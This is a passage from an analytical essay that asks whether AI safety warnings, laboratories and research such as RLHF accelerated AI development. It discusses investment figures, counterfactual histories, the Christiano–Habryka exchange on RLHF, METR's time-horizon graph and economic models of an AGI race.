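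Mallaby describes a similar effect. He attributes the hasty release to the false rumour about Anthropic and, according to *Book review*, concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on DeepMind's lawn.

ChatGPT is a strong rival explanation for the investment boom because it changed little technically. Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved version of an existing OpenAI model with a more convenient web page, and he thinks nobody inside or outside the company foresaw how popular it would be. The case for scaling had already been public for two and a half years. The new information was that ordinary people wanted the product, and Google's leaders reorganised their AI research in response. Belief in scaling had mattered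 a great deal earlier, since OpenAI would not have had such a model to release without it, but the people at OpenAI who held that belief had reached it before Branwen wrote his essay.

Spending has since exceeded anything Jones imagined for the near term. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) gives their plans for 2026 as about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet account for about $595 billion of the total, roughly ten times the $60 billion that Jones estimated for the three in 2020.

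Sales explain a good part of this. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A company that sees customers buying AI services that quickly has a commercial reason to build data centres, whatever it thinks about AGI.

But current sales can't explain all of it. The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. They are betting on future demand, which depends partly on models continuing to improve with scale. In 2020 investors had to take that improvement largely on trust from OpenAI's charts and a few enthusiasts. By 2026 companies could see several generations of better models and the revenue each had earned, so an essay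 could add much less to what they already knew.

### *Situational Awareness* and its fund

The clearest case of writing about scaling leading to investment came four years after Branwen's essay. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that extends the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concludes that AGI by 2027 is plausible. He expected companies to build computing clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually a trillion. Branwen's essay now links to the series as further reading, but the link doesn't show whether Branwen influenced Aschenbrenner.

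Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. The link between writing and money is unusually direct in this case, because investors were paying the writer to act on his forecast. But Friedman and Gross were already investing in AI, so some of this money might have gone into the industry anyway.

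Much less of it went into building AI. The fund's public filings from 2025 list mainly shares and options in companies that make chips, generate electricity or run data centres. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner rather than the company, although the demand can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Buying newly issued shares or stakes in private companies would finance construction directly, but these filings cover only listed securities and don't show how investors acquired them. Even if all $1.5 billion had paid for new data centres, it would have been less than half of one percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent in 2025.

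## Estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and the dispute over publishing

People who imagine AI's history without the safety community's warnings disagree mainly about how long companies would have overlooked scaling and how fast they would have caught up once somebody noticed it.

### Histories without the warnings

One defence of the early safety movement takes the form of a fictional history, and it includes a concession that the movement sped AI up. In this history, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Neural networks still learn to recognise photographs, but companies start buying chips for them years later than they did in reality. Google, Microsoft and a handful of Chinese laboratories lead the field and are interested in translation and licence plates. Large language models first appear as a dull cloud-computing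 service, somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in quality.

Hobbyists then train bigger models on stolen data and notice that they work better. They can't afford to go further, but the large companies quietly take up the idea over the next couple of years. By early 2027 those companies are spending billions of dollars on models and running them on chips several years better than the ones that trained GPT-4. AI starts more slowly but then advances much faster, and mostly catches up with where it would have been anyway. Because nobody spent the previous decade worrying about such systems, safety work consists of dashboards and repairs made after accidents.

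This is an extreme form of the overhang argument, and it depends on chips continuing to improve on schedule even though AI companies buy far fewer of them. The story partly explains this with an invented deal in which ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so production can grow quickly later. The deal has little to do with whether anyone warned about AI, but without it the catch-up would take longer and the warnings would have brought AGI forward after all. The author admits that none of the story is evidence.

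A sceptical reply is that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like ours, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025 and less work on safety. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy courses and science fiction. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a major cultural event, and Kurzweil and Moravec were already forecasting when computers would match people. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions sped things up, but without them some other combination of founders and funders would have done something similar a little later.

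If AI would have been six months to a year behind without the warnings, then the progress made in the 14 to 14.5 years after DeepMind's founding in 2010 would have taken 15 years. The warnings would then have raised the average pace by about 3% to 7%. That effect is small compared with the claim that they started the race, but large for a few writers and their readers to have had.

The fictional history's author thinks this reply treats technology as predetermined. He questions whether Microsoft and Facebook, had they led the field with the goals they then had, would have concentrated on language models at all. He also argues that solar power languished for a couple of decades without excitement and market pressure, and that companies whose founders worried about safety still behave very differently from those whose founders did not. In the months after GPT-3, the large companies were slow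 to scale up even with a working example, which supports his first point. The solar comparison is weaker because solar panels stayed expensive for decades, whereas any company willing to spend a few million dollars could have built a language model good enough to sell.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gives the warnings a much larger role. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI overall. Berger thought the community had hardly grappled with this possibility, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad. This was awkward for him to raise because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI. Nielsen's conclusion holds only if nobody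 else would have started comparable laboratories soon afterwards.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, goes further. In *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a June 2024 essay in Salon, Torres argues that no group has done more to accelerate the race than the people warning about it, and finds it plausible that there probably wouldn't be a race without them. As evidence, Torres cites Thiel's meeting with Hassabis, Tallinn's funding of Anthropic and 2011 investment in DeepMind, and SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001. The list's stated topics included strategies to accelerate the Singularity, the point at which AI starts redesigning itself. Shane Legg wrote for the list years before he co-founded DeepMind.

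These connections are good evidence for the same essay's more cautious claim that DeepMind might not have got started when it did, but much weaker evidence that there would be no race. There would be no race only if Google, Microsoft and Baidu had stayed out of AGI until today, and all three were bidding for Hinton's team in 2012.

Torres also explains why people who feared AGI went on to build it. Many of them expected somebody to build it eventually and thought it might as well be them. Torres's charge is much weaker if they were right, because their companies then changed who leads the field more than when AGI arrives. Otherwise, the charge stands and they no longer have their best excuse for building AGI.

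### When safety research makes models better

The safety community has argued about safety research that may have made AI more powerful at least as much as it has about starting laboratories that openly set out to build AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) defined the term "capabilities externality" in a way that researchers can measure, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. If a method that improves a model's score on a safety test also raises its general abilities, such as its accuracy on ordinary tasks, that rise is the externality. They consider its overall effect on safety mixed, because a more capable model can avoid some failures but can also do more damage.

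Two of their examples are teaching a model what users prefer and making it truthful, which many people would call safety goals. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns their preferences across summarising, answering questions and writing code may simply become better at all three. Truthfulness combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (being confident only when likely to be right). Raising accuracy makes a model more capable, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

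They ask researchers to report each method's effect on both the safety score and general ability. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it has seen before. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a higher safety score may only mean that the model has improved at everything. But some methods improve detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict, which is the kind of progress they want.

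Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can already work on plenty of neglected safety problems, and that the rest of the field will supply better models in time. The second point somewhat weakens their warning, because if others are about to make an advance anyway, a safety researcher who makes it first brings it forward only a little.

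### RLHF and the price of ChatGPT

The safety community's most debated test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted a basic way to make AI do what people want before attempting harder problems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

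Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended that decision. He thought RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. The more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contributions to be small too.

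His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI made him one of the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten. He estimated the speed-up at a few tenths of a percent over those years, which perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have built up an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then reacting more abruptly when they found out what it could do. He would rather the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field already spending the larger sum has less room for a sudden jump. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind. In his view, these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slowly.

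Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. No other laboratory had implemented RLHF except Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. Christiano credited ChatGPT's popularity to its simple, free interface and to improvements in the underlying model. He expected John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done RLHF, or something equally good, without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety. If so, Schulman's willingness is weak evidence of what people outside the safety community would have done.

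Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they had settled what to count. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that figure, and estimated that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought AGI would come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka assumed that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and would do three to five times as much to hasten it. He also gave some weight to the chance that rivalry between Google and Microsoft would make a much bigger difference.

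Christiano had complained that if one product deserved credit for $10 billion, the credit due to all comparable causes would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. He later pointed out a flaw in this argument. When independent causes vary at random, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. A hundred such causes that each shift investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical total shift of $100 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Many people can therefore each have had a surprisingly large influence, which is a reason not to dismiss claims like Altman's merely because many others seem to deserve credit too.

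Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner and differently, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but if he counts RLHF's early arrival as a benefit to safety, he can't treat its early arrival as a product as negligible. Someone else objected to the overhang argument, writing that it would be better if everyone agreed not to rush, and that reckless developers can use advanced AI as easily as careful ones. Christiano's argument is strongest if no such agreement was possible.

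Anthropic tried holding back a release on its own. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November, apparently because of a false rumour about Anthropic's plans. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, when it no longer seemed far ahead of what the public could use. So Anthropic's restraint postponed the chatbot boom by about half a year at most. If Christiano is right that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed AGI by only one to four weeks, that restraint can't have delayed AGI much.

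### New recruits and METR's graph

Researchers can test a method like RLHF for an externality by comparing scores, because the method changes the model itself, but they have no such test for an essay, a forecast or a conversation that persuades somebody to work on AI. Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, said 2026 was an especially good time to urge smart friends to switch to AI safety. Whether that is good advice depends partly on how many of those friends would speed up AI development.

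Some on LessWrong think the danger has mostly passed. They argue that the safety community did a modest share of all work on AI capabilities but a much larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously, which is how it helped create the leading laboratories. Now that researchers and executives commonly discuss AGI, they think one more person hearing about it from a friend makes little difference. One version of this argument acknowledges that the earlier effect was large. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation organisation METR, reportedly predicted in 2021 that safety researchers would accelerate AI quite a bit, and supporters of the argument think she was right.

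Their opponents distinguish between believing in AGI because it has become respectable and thinking independently about where AI is going. Independent thinkers work out what should come next, and many then build it. Most machine-learning researchers, including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, still don't take seriously the idea that AI might improve itself far beyond human ability. Anthropic's staff are more likely to take it seriously, and on this view that helped Anthropic catch up with both laboratories after starting far behind. If this is right, the safety community is still attracting the people most likely to speed up AI. The opponents also want to count helping to found a laboratory as capabilities work, which would make the community's share of the past decade's progress very large.

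Anthropic's rise is decent evidence that its founders' beliefs helped, but they had also built GPT-3 and later received billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so it is hard to tell how much their unusual view of the future helped the company catch up. There is also more competition to be a visionary now. When only a few hundred people were thinking hard about AGI, each of them could plausibly contribute a new idea, but companies now pay a great many people to do that thinking.

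The same critics think Barnes underestimates how much METR contributes to acceleration. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In 2025 the best systems managed about an hour, up from 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that, and anyone can plot this trend and extend it.

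Such a graph could attract money because it shows hours of skilled work, which have a price, unlike the prediction error in a scaling law. But the critics name no investor who put in money because of it, and by the time it appeared companies could also look at their own sales. Governments and worried members of the public can read the same graph, so it may increase support for regulation as well as investment.

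An investor could also read too much into the graph. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, a main author of the METR paper behind the measurement, warns against inferring much from a time horizon of months or years. He points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might or might not be able to replace an employee for three years, and METR can't tell which because none of its tasks require repeated exchanges with a person.

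### More companies and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish starting new laboratories from funding existing ones. People who accuse the safety community of acceleration often treat the two as the same offence. In the paper's economic model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe and delays AGI's arrival.

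Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes each one devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources also always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for them, and extra resources lower the risk because firms can do more safety work alongside development. Above a critical number of firms, AGI's expected value is negative, but they race anyway, and extra resources raise the risk.

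Firms race for a prize with negative expected value because staying out doesn't protect them. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is a loss of 100 for everyone, and otherwise gives the winner 100. The winner's expected result is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and everyone else's is −60. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather be the winner.

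*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of when to invest under uncertainty. A firm usually gains by waiting to learn more before it commits. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", competition removes that advantage, and firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Applied to the early laboratories, the model suggests that Thiel's investment in DeepMind, made when it had hardly any competitors, could have brought AGI forward while making it safer. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to judge because the model's result about adding firms assumes that total resources stay fixed, and both companies also attracted new money. Founding them probably sped AI up through both the extra competition and the extra money, and the competition probably raised the risk. But the model assumes that firms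 already believe AGI is worth racing for, so it can't be used to estimate how many would have believed that without the warnings.

The model helps explain why Anthropic's restraint in 2022 achieved so little. In it, rivals also slow down when a firm convincingly commits to going slower. Anthropic held Claude back without publicly committing to go slower, and OpenAI seems to have believed that a launch was coming.
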